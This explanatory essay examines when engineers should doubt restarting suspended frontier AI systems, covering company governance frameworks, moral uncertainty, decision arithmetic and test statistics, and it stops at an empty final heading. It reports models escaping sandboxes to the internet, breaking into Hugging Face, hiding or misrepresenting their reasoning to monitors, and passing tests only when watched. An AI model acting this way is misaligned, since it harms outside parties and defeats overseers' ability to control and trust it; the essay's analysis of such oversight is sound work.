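# Should AI engineers question switching a powerful system back on?

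## What it means to restore an AI system, and who decides

To restore an AI system is to bring back one that its developer or a government had stopped. Companies that build the most capable models did this several times in 2025 and 2026, by returning products to users, restarting paused training, and letting their own staff work with models again after security incidents. A suspension is meant to be temporary, so somebody eventually has to judge that the reason for it has gone, or that it matters less than the drawbacks of keeping the system off. Engineers do most of the work that leads up to that judgement and nearly all of the work that follows from it. The question of when they should doubt it is as much about professional ethics as about software, and answering it takes some knowledge of how these systems are developed and who has authority over them.

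### From training to public release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts until the model predicts text well, and then until it follows instructions and completes tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks now include writing and running code, so a model can interact with other computers during training.

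OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Engineers evaluate the model throughout all three stages, measuring what it can do, how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat or escape, and whether the barriers around it hold.

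Outsiders know least about the internal deployment stage, when a model the public has never seen may already have considerable reach. Employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post.

Safeguards are the measures around a model that block, detect or limit harmful behaviour or misuse. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers that it planned in 2024 against misuse: controls on who gets access, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), slower monitoring after the fact, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get round a model's restrictions. To guard against harm that the model itself might start, OpenAI relies on monitoring, on training the model to stay within its authority, and on security that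 limits what it can access. Because safeguards can change while the weights stay the same, a company can bring back the same model with different safeguards, or a retrained model with the old ones. The word "restoration" covers both cases.

### Kinds of restoration

| Kind | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a suspended product | Access for users | Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that went back to users after a suspension |
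| Restart of paused training | The process that changes the weights | OpenAI's most capable models, after an 11-day stop in autumn 2026 |
| Renewed internal use | Access for the company's own staff and systems | Code-running work in OpenAI's research clusters, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Return of a retired model | An older model that a newer one had replaced | GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back in 2025 after users objected |

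IT之家 reports that the autumn stop came after a model in training used a flaw in network settings to reach the internet. The internal case came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused work in which models could run code or use internet tools. It then opened a narrower, more secure route for running code and assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume. Restoration is often partial like this, and an engineer may agree with bringing back one part but not another.

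GPT-4o fits the list less neatly, because OpenAI had retired it in favour of a successor and did not have to fix a fault before bringing it back. Another borderline case is a model that a company holds back before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. Releasing such a model later is not strictly a restoration, but the people who work on it face much the same question.

### The engineers, and what they can see

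Four groups of engineers take part in a restoration, although one person may do two of the jobs. Those who train the model know which tasks it was trained on and what its graders rewarded, but they are poorly placed to know how the public uses it. Evaluators see how it fails in tests, which may differ from how it fails in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The engineers who build safeguards see attempted misuse and the alerts it triggers, and they know how often their classifiers miss. They may know little about why a new version of the model behaves as it does.

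The people who run the service see traffic, outages and complaints, and they work closest to the controls that stop and restart it. OpenAI has built what it calls a Control Room into the infrastructure that runs its models. IT之家 reports that it halts further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, without relying on each project to have its own shutdown mechanism. Restarting takes longer because someone must first decide that the conditions for it have been met.

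Engineers' limited view of these decisions is partly deliberate. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included role-based permissions, separate compartments for different kinds of sensitive material, and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets Californian and European law, allows only authorised staff to access the parameters of unreleased models. These rules protect against theft and sabotage, and few people would want them removed, but they also mean that an engineer who doubts a decision may see only part of the evidence behind it.

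OpenAI's framework lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and of the recommendation on capabilities and safeguards, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. A summary contains much less than the full evidence, but it lets an engineer find out whether the advisers had considered the fault that worries her.

Staff also have some power to stop an AI system's activity. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. People fairly low in the organisation can therefore stop a single activity, but others make the larger decision to resume. Neither Help Net Security nor IT之家 names an engineer who objected to any of these restarts.

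### Who decides at OpenAI

The current published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But the November post still assigns review and oversight to the same two bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

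The procedure starts with two documents. One describes what the model can do in the areas where OpenAI tracks severe risk (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself). The other describes the safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads both. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

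The advisers have limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms, chooses their chair, and may decide without them. OpenAI's framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Above the chief executive, the board's committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. These powers allow the board and its committee to intervene, but the framework does not require the chief executive to obtain the board's consent first. The November post is worded more loosely still, stating that determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open how many are.

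### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic instead separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. The policy relies mainly on the Risk Report, a published document in which Anthropic explains why it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks.

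In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, finds that version 3.0 of the policy has veto points for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when capabilities make a big advance. The Trust is a group of outside trustees who appoint members of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz is sceptical about how much any of this binds the company, since Anthropic can change the text at any time, and he reads it as a plan of action. According to Anthropic, the Trust gained powers in April 2026 to request an external review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers have more to do with scrutinising the company's reasoning than with deciding whether to switch a system on.

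Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that has reached one of the listed danger levels can be released to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For some kinds of risk, the same rule applies to high-risk internal use. At the higher levels, the reviewers also need a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. The framework does not name this function or its members, and its one-paragraph governance section does not mention any power of a board to reverse a decision.

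In its yearly responsibility update, Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and a council on artificial general intelligence that includes senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a separate Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and the reliance on internal judgement heavy, which seems fair based on the published text. The public cannot tell who would have approved restoring a system, although an engineer at Google DeepMind presumably knows whom to ask.

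### Is there a separate rule for restoring a system?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. But neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind sets out a separate procedure for switching a system back on, and none of the headings in Anthropic's policy concerns it. The rules for releasing a system therefore have to cover restoring one, which they do imperfectly.

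OpenAI's framework applies to a "new or updated deployment" that might reach a danger threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Read literally, this could allow an unchanged model with a report on file to return without a new review. The framework applies again if deployment conditions change significantly and the old report no longer reasonably applies, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI also commits to reviewing its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. This is the closest the framework comes to a rule for restoring a released product, but it leaves out who must be satisfied before service resumes. OpenAI is also required to halt further development of models that reach Critical, the highest capability level, until it has specified adequate safeguards, which at least implies a condition for starting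 again.

The incident procedure in OpenAI's governance framework has the same gap. It runs from detection through root cause to longer-term repairs, with a retrospective "if needed", but includes no decision to restart. Another provision in the framework is more useful. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. An engineer who could show that one of those conditions had occurred would be arguing from the company's own reasoning. Guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

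Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model when their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for acceptance. An incident may also lead staff to update the safety case, which goes back to the governance function if the update is material. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The veto points that Mowshowitz describes concern big advances in capability, so they probably would not apply to a model that returns unchanged.

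Many of the checks in the companies' frameworks start when a model becomes more capable. A restored model may be no more capable than before, but the evidence about it has changed. A defender of the companies could reply that restoration needs no separate test, because the companies can repeat a sound release test. The frameworks allow this but do not clearly require it for a model that returns unchanged, so a good deal depends on whether somebody inside the company asks for the test.

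### How restoration differs from a first release

Engineers debating a first release argue from tests and forecasts about harm that has not happened, whereas a decision to restore a system follows something that has. If a safeguard failed, the earlier approval rested on a mistake, and the people who gave it may now be judging the repair. If a government ordered the stop, the company may proceed once officials lift the order, but that does not settle whether it should, because officials may have acted for reasons that had little to do with the fault an engineer has in mind.

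The other difference is that people may have come to depend on the system. Delaying a product that nobody has used yet has little effect on any identifiable person, whereas withdrawing one affects users who had built work or habits around it. People inside the company can depend on it too. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the August 2026 pause that until the training runs met the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Those people were the engineers' colleagues. So an engineer who doubts a restoration has better evidence than she would have had before the launch, but she has to raise her doubt among people who are waiting for the system to come back.

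## Moral doubt and technical doubt

An engineer who hesitates over a restart may have technical doubts, moral doubts or both. Technical doubt is uncertainty about whether a system works as claimed or whether a fault has been fixed. Moral doubt is uncertainty about whether an act is right, such as whether the company should switch the system on even if the repair works. It can remain when everybody agrees on the technical facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers, so she would still be unsure whether she must give the money away even if she learned more about bed nets.

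A rough way to tell moral doubt from technical doubt is to ask whether more testing would settle it. An engineer who would drop her objection after another thousand clean test runs has a technical doubt, but if she would still object after a perfect result, her doubt is at least partly something else. Most real doubts are mixed, because how much testing is enough depends on how bad a failure would be, and for whom.

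Fear is different from both moral and technical doubt. An engineer may be afraid of a system she has good reason to think is safe, or calm about one she thinks it is wrong to run. Fear can be a good reason to look again, especially if she has seen the system fail, but her colleagues can't weigh it until she says what she expects to happen and to whom. Disagreement with company strategy is also separate. An engineer who thinks an old model wastes computing power that a newer one needs is arguing about the company's interests, and she could lose that argument without anyone being wronged.

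### Two engineers and one restart

In autumn 2026, OpenAI stopped training for 11 days after a model got out to the internet, then restarted it. No engineer is on record as objecting to the restart, so this example uses two imaginary engineers and invented figures. Both have read the same report on the repair. The new barrier held in every test, and both put the chance of another escape during the next training run at 1 in 200.

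They may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The first engineer compares 1 in 200 with the risk the company was running before the incident, and sees an improvement. The second thinks about where an escaped model might end up, and would not accept those odds for anything that could reach a hospital's computers. Better tests could change the estimate of 1 in 200, but each engineer would still have to decide what level of risk to accept.

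The people put at risk may not have consented. OpenAI's staff know roughly what they work with, and its customers have agreed to terms of use, but Hugging Face had agreed to nothing before OpenAI's models broke into it in July. The first engineer might answer that every powerful technology exposes strangers to some risk, and drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission. The second might reply that pedestrians live under traffic laws they had some part in making.

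That reply raises the question of whether the company has the right to decide. An engineer could think that the risk is small and that getting each person's consent is impossible, yet still deny that a private company may accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Her colleague could say that the law leaves the decision with the company and that an elected government can change the law. Running the tests again would not help them settle this disagreement.

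### What a delay for testing is worth

Moral judgements also enter calculations that look purely technical. The numbers in this example are invented. Restoring a system now brings benefits worth 100 units. The probability that the system has a hidden fault is p, and the fault would cause a loss of 1,500 units. The company could instead delay for more testing, which would lose 20 units. If there is a fault, the tests find it 80% of the time, and the system then stays off.

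Restoring now is worth 100 − 1,500p on average. Testing first can turn out in three ways. With probability 1 − p there is no fault, and the company gets its 100. With probability 0.8p the tests catch a fault, and it gets nothing. With probability 0.2p the tests miss the fault, and the company gets the benefit and the harm together, a net loss of 1,400. The delay costs 20 in every case, so testing first is worth

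−20 + 100(1 − p) + 0.2p(100 − 1,500) = 80 − 380p.

Testing first is better once p exceeds 20/1,120, or about 1.8%.

| Chance of a hidden fault | Restore now | Test first | Leave off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 76 | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | 61 | 0 |
| 10% | −50 | 42 | 0 |
| 25% | −275 | −15 | 0 |

An engineer can therefore ask for a delay without believing that the system is probably faulty, because a 1 in 50 chance of a fault is enough to justify one. The threshold is the cost of the delay divided by the share of faults that the tests catch multiplied by the difference between the harm and the benefit, (harm − benefit). It doubles if the delay costs twice as much or if the tests catch half as many faults. If the chance of a fault is above about 21%, even testing is not worthwhile, and the company should leave the system off.

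Now suppose two engineers agree that p is 1.2%. One puts the harm at 1,500 and would restore the system now, since that is worth 82 and testing first is worth about 75. Her colleague thinks harm to people who never accepted the risk should count double, so he puts it at 3,000. He would test first, which is now worth about 72, compared with 64 for restoring. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and their disagreement is entirely moral.

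The sum ignores who gains and who loses, so 1,500 units of harm to one outside firm count the same as 1,500 spread over the users who enjoy the benefits. It also assumes engineers stop when they find a fault, but they would normally repair it and try again, which makes testing worth more than the example suggests. Finally, p is often little better than a guess. Two careful people could put it at 1% and 3% without either making a mistake, and the evidence that a repair worked is a large subject in itself.

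Other gaps are harder to fill with better numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, absolute moral constraints are hard to fit into calculations of this type, as is the idea that exposing somebody to a risk matters even if no harm results. Such calculations may also give implausible weight to tiny chances of enormous disasters. If the harm in the example were a billion units instead of 1,500, restoring now would be the wrong choice whenever the chance of a fault exceeded about 1 in 40 million. No engineer could show that a complex system meets that standard. Some people would conclude that the system should stay off, and others that the method fails in this case.

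### Whether moral doubt should change what one does

Philosophers disagree about how people should act when they are unsure what is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think people should take that uncertainty into account. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness means the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral view. To apply the rule, a person multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each view by her confidence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

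In another invented case, an engineer has 70% confidence in a moral view that scores restoring a system at +10 because it does more good than harm. She has 30% confidence in a view that scores restoring it at −50 because it wrongs the people exposed. Weighted by her confidence, restoring scores 7 − 15 = −8. If waiting scores 0 on both views, she should wait, although she thinks restoring is probably permissible. The rule works only if she can put the views' scores on one scale. Some views only rank the options, and others leave certain options unranked, so MacAskill and colleagues defend different rules for cases where the sum has no clear meaning.

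The Oxford blog post *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) makes the case more simply. A driver should slow down at a blind corner even though she will probably hit nobody, because hitting someone would be very bad. Similarly, someone who kills animals for food, thinking it is probably fine, still risks doing a serious wrong for no comparable moral gain. Alexander Guerrero defended similar caution in "Don't Know, Don't Kill" (2007).

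In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) rejects the comparison between moral and factual risk. His character Carla is baking a cake and finds an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds syrup but could hold arsenic. It would be wrong for her to use it. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is almost certain, correctly in the story, that it is permissible. Weatherson thinks she may have the steak, because her doubt is only about morality, while Carla's is about what is in the bottle.

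Weatherson's main reason concerns motives. Good people care about particular things, such as honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends, and someone who dives into a river to save a child does it for the child. If Martha gave up the steak merely in case eating it was wrong, she would be acting out of concern for morality as such, whatever it turned out to require. Weatherson, following Michael Smith, regards that concern as a kind of fetish.

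Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then someone who acts on a false moral view is blameless. She argues that such people are not blameless, so people ought to do what morality in fact requires. Weatherson's example of a father in the 1950s supports her premise that they are not blameless. The father sincerely believes that only his son needs a college fund, and his daughter misses college as a result. He should feel guilty when he sees his mistake, whereas a woman whose husband falls ill after she takes him to a good restaurant need not.

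Claire Field notes that several rival accounts agree that ignoring the doubt would be reckless, and that Harman and Weatherson dissent. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that acting on moral doubt requires a fetish about rightness or that such a motive would be bad, and adds that the quality of a person's motives does not settle what she should do. The last point seems right, because a cautious act could be correct even if done for an odd reason.

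Weatherson's stronger argument is that supporters of caution disagree among themselves. One says to choose the option most likely to be permissible, another the option with the best expected moral value, and he constructs a case in which the best option under the first rule is the worst under the second. An agent who wants to respect her own uncertainty then has to account for her uncertainty about the rules for handling it, and so on without end, so at some point she has to rely on a standard that she might sincerely reject.

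The dispute matters less for engineers than one might expect. A hidden fault is like Carla's bottle, and both sides agree that running such a risk can be wrong. Weatherson also accepts that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly, or because she would object if others did the same to her. An engineer can usually state her doubt in these terms. "Hugging Face never agreed to this" is a more definite reason for her colleagues to consider than "this might be wrong".

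Weatherson acknowledges that the argument for caution works best when one option is clearly safe, as tofu is for Martha. He credits the philosopher D. Moller with the point that lawmakers rarely have such an option, because a ban can also wrong people. Engineers are often in the same position. If patients or small businesses have come to rely on a system, keeping it off is also morally risky.

Moller's example is close to what happens in AI companies. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can choose between two research plans, one of which would save him a little paperwork. Four of the ten members of his ethics committee think that plan would be a moral catastrophe, while all ten think the other is acceptable. Moller thinks it would be wrong for Frank to choose the plan with less paperwork. Weatherson mostly agrees, but for different reasons. He argues that a dean has duties to his institution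 and its committee, and that the four members probably know something about the plan's effects that Frank does not. If they disagreed with Frank only about moral theory, Weatherson says, Frank could ignore them. An executive with a divided safety group would be rash to assume that its members disagree only about moral theory without finding out what the minority knows.

### Why the most worried person is often mistaken

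An engineer who decides that her doubt should count still has to consider why she has it when most of her colleagues do not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone. Each person estimates the action's value to everybody, with some random error. The action goes ahead if even one estimate is positive, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, whose estimate is probably much too high.

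If each of N people has a probability q of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then makes the mistake about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about half.

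The same thing happens in reverse when any one person can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If a restoration is really worth +1 and any one of four engineers can prevent it, at least one will block it about half the time. With twenty engineers, this rises to about 97%. The most worried of the twenty has probably overestimated the danger, because hers is the most extreme of twenty imperfect estimates. She may still be right that the restoration would do harm, but if she finds that she is the only one who wants to stop it, she should assume it is somewhat less bad than it looks to her.

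Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning, or adjust their estimates to allow for the chance that they are the outlier. They can also leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution while keeping their own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this last option as "comply in action, defy in thought".

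All of this counts against acting alone much more than against speaking up. An engineer who secretly disables a restart decides the matter on her own estimate, whereas telling the group why she is worried gives it more information and leaves the decision with it. If she stayed silent, the group's judgement would be worse, because its average would leave out the most pessimistic estimate. In 1974, after worried scientists spoke up, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced broad agreement on conditions for resuming.

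Going to the press is a harder case because one person can do it alone and nobody can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They suggest that although most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against him, a vote might properly include outsiders too, many of whom would have supported the leak. This matters a great deal for AI, since nearly everyone exposed to a frontier model is outside the company that runs it.

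The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises another concession, that history does not clearly favour conformity. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, though Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember. Applying the model inside a company is also a problem, because it assumes that people's errors are independent and not biased in one direction. Engineers who read the same summary and want the same product back may all be too optimistic. The most worried person could then be the closest to the truth, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that deferring to a biased procedure is a danger.

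### The dispute over unreleased models

Engineers' doubts became public on 24 November 2026, when the news site Axios reported a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the discussions, some outside the companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The models had reportedly become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

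The companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some people favoured a compromise in which outsiders would get only limited access, through products for business, science and mathematics. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of control. Others were not convinced and wanted training to stop.

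Predicting whether research will make control achievable does not settle whether to stop, so the disagreement about control may be partly moral even though it looks technical. Two researchers could both give a solution an even chance of arriving in time and still disagree about whether to continue. Someone could also be confident of a solution and still want to wait for it. Mills does not report why some want training to stop, so it is impossible to tell how much of the split is moral.

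One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That would undermine the rough test for telling technical doubt from moral doubt. When a model may be deceiving its testers, another thousand clean runs resolve little of the technical doubt, so engineers cannot wait for a technical answer before deciding how much unresolved doubt it is right to impose on other people.

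Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders were out of touch with how serious the risks were. These doubts are about who should decide, so better test results would not remove them, and keeping models internal might not either. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that The Tennessee Holler, commenting on the story, asked why firms should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous to release.

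According to Mills, OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements might delay future models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Business Today also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry risks. Anthropic's answer is a fair objection to treating internal use as the safe option, but in these replies neither company said what would lead it to stop training. IBTimes UK notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the charge about profits.

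Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a middle course between continuing and stopping. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Common limits would address a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most confident company can go ahead whatever the others think. But Pachocki left open what the milestone would be and who would check it, and the two sides inside the companies would be most likely to disagree on those points.

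The evidence from Axios has limits. It has more than two dozen sources, so the worry is not confined to one employee, and some of it is on the record. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. But "many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority, and Axios does not say how many of its sources work at either company. People who talk to reporters may well be more worried than their colleagues. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that outsiders cannot judge the scale of the danger while the models' characteristics stay secret. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, which would at least let someone ask them whether they doubt the tests, the executives or the whole enterprise. The published account covers releasing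 and training new models, and mentions no one who objected to bringing back a particular system that the company had stopped.

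## What should be shown before a stopped system is switched back on

Engineers usually have to decide about a restart while some of their doubts remain, so they need a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A burden of proof settles this by requiring one side, either those who want to proceed or those who want to wait, to make its case. If the case falls short, that side loses. A criminal court, for example, acquits a defendant when the prosecution leaves reasonable doubt, because the prosecution carries the burden. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how strong the case must be. A company could place the burden on the people who want a restart, and then accept fairly modest evidence or ask for something close to certainty.

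OpenAI has worded the rule in two ways. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). Too little evidence that the model would behave as intended was enough to keep the run off. In a post of 6 September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". Under that wording, work can continue until someone finds such a risk. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns restarting and the second stopping. But an engineer with a serious worry that she cannot yet prove is in a much stronger position under the first. Engineers faced something like the second before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, when managers in effect asked them to prove that the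 launch was unsafe.

### The argument over who carries the burden

The best reason to put the burden of proof on those who want a restart is that a failure is evidence of further faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is 80% confident that its safety process is sound. A sound process would let through a serious failure in 2% of years, and a weak one in 20%. One failure then raises the probability that the process is weak from 20% to about 71%, or 0.04/(0.04 + 0.016). Engineers may repair the fault within a day, but the repair is often checked by the same process that let the fault through.

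The people who want to restart are also better able to supply evidence. They have the logs, the model and the computers to test it on, whereas an engineer outside the project may have only a summary. Waiting is usually easier to reverse than restarting, because a company can still start a training run a week late but cannot retrieve data that an escaped model has sent to strangers.

But keeping a system off also harms people, including some who work on safety. When OpenAI raised its security requirements in August, a significant number of research workloads had to wait until staff moved them to better-protected environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move, which limited the damage. Even so, a long pause can delay the research that would show whether a restart is safe.

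The stop may also have been a mistake. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff pause suspicious activity unless they can show that the alarm was false, so some of what they pause will be harmless. If they always had to spend weeks proving that a restart was safe, they would hesitate before stopping anything, and the company would be less safe. Some standards are also impossible to meet. Anthropic thinks that developers probably cannot make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that demanded complete resistance would amount to a permanent ban.

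These objections mostly concern how much proof to require, and they give little reason to make the people who want to wait prove that there is a danger. If an alarm was false, the team that wants to restart can normally show what set it off, and a short check is enough. After a real escape, the team should have to explain the cause, show that the repair works, and give some reason to think that other faults would be found before they did much harm. The standard should rise with the damage a second failure could do. It also helps to write down the criteria before testing begins, because a team that chooses them afterwards can choose ones the system has already met.

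### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a repaired system fails at some unknown rate r, so that each test has a probability r of showing a failure. If the tests are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

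The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 tests would all pass no more than about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before they tested it.

Establishing a low failure rate takes many tests. Two engineers who put the chance of an escape during a training run at 1 in 200 would need about 600 clean runs to support that figure by testing alone. No company will carry out 600 frontier training runs, so the engineers have to test pieces of a run and argue that the pieces represent the whole. The scale of use also matters, because 300 clean tests are consistent with almost 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

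One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the team fixes the fault, it should restart the count, because the 299 passes came before the fix.

### Whether the repair reached the cause

The rule of three ignores what engineers already know about a repair. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it missed the real cause of the failure, and that a system which still has the fault would pass the test 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such repairs, 200 would miss the cause, and 60 of those systems would pass anyway. The other 800 systems, which the engineers really have repaired, would all pass. So 860 systems pass, and 60 of them are still faulty:

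(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.06/0.86, or about 7%.

Passing the test has cut the chance of a remaining fault from 20% to 7%, but that may not be enough. In the earlier example about the value of a delay, restoring the system brought 100 units of benefit and a hidden fault did 1,500 units of harm. With a 7% chance of a fault, the expected net benefit of restoring it is about −5 units, so the company should still not do it. Passing a second test of equal quality would lower the chance to about 2.2% if its errors were independent of the first test's, and the expected net benefit would then be about 67 units.

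Independence is difficult to achieve. If the first test missed the fault because it never exercised the relevant part of the system, running it again will miss the fault again, and the chance stays at 7%. The result also depends heavily on how often a faulty system passes:

| Chance that a faulty system passes | Chance of a remaining fault after one pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 60% | 13% |
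| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

The last row matters for AI in particular. A model that can detect when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, passes whether or not the engineers have fixed it, so its pass is no evidence that the repair worked. Engineers can at least measure the figure for the original fault by switching the repair off, running the test on the old system, and counting how often it passes. Without that figure, they can't judge how strongly a pass after the repair suggests that the fault is gone.

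### Tests built around a known fault

After an incident, engineers naturally write tests that recreate it. Suppose a system has ten unrelated faults, each of which causes a failure once in 1,000 tasks, so that together they cause about one failure in 100. After one fault causes an incident, the engineers repair it and write 500 tests based on what happened, and the system passes them all. The failure rate has fallen only from 1% to 0.9%, because nine faults remain and none of the tests could have triggered them. Applying the rule of three to these tests would wrongly put the rate below 0.6%.

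The arithmetic is correct, but the tests do not resemble the tasks the system will perform. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only in situations like the ones the engineers tested. Tests of a known fault are still necessary, since they show whether the repair works and whether a later change has undone it. They may also reveal more than they do in the example, because real faults are often related. A model that ignores one restriction to finish a task may ignore others for the same reason, and training it out of one habit could weaken the rest. Engineers have to study cases to find out how far that happens.

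### The return of Claude Fable 5

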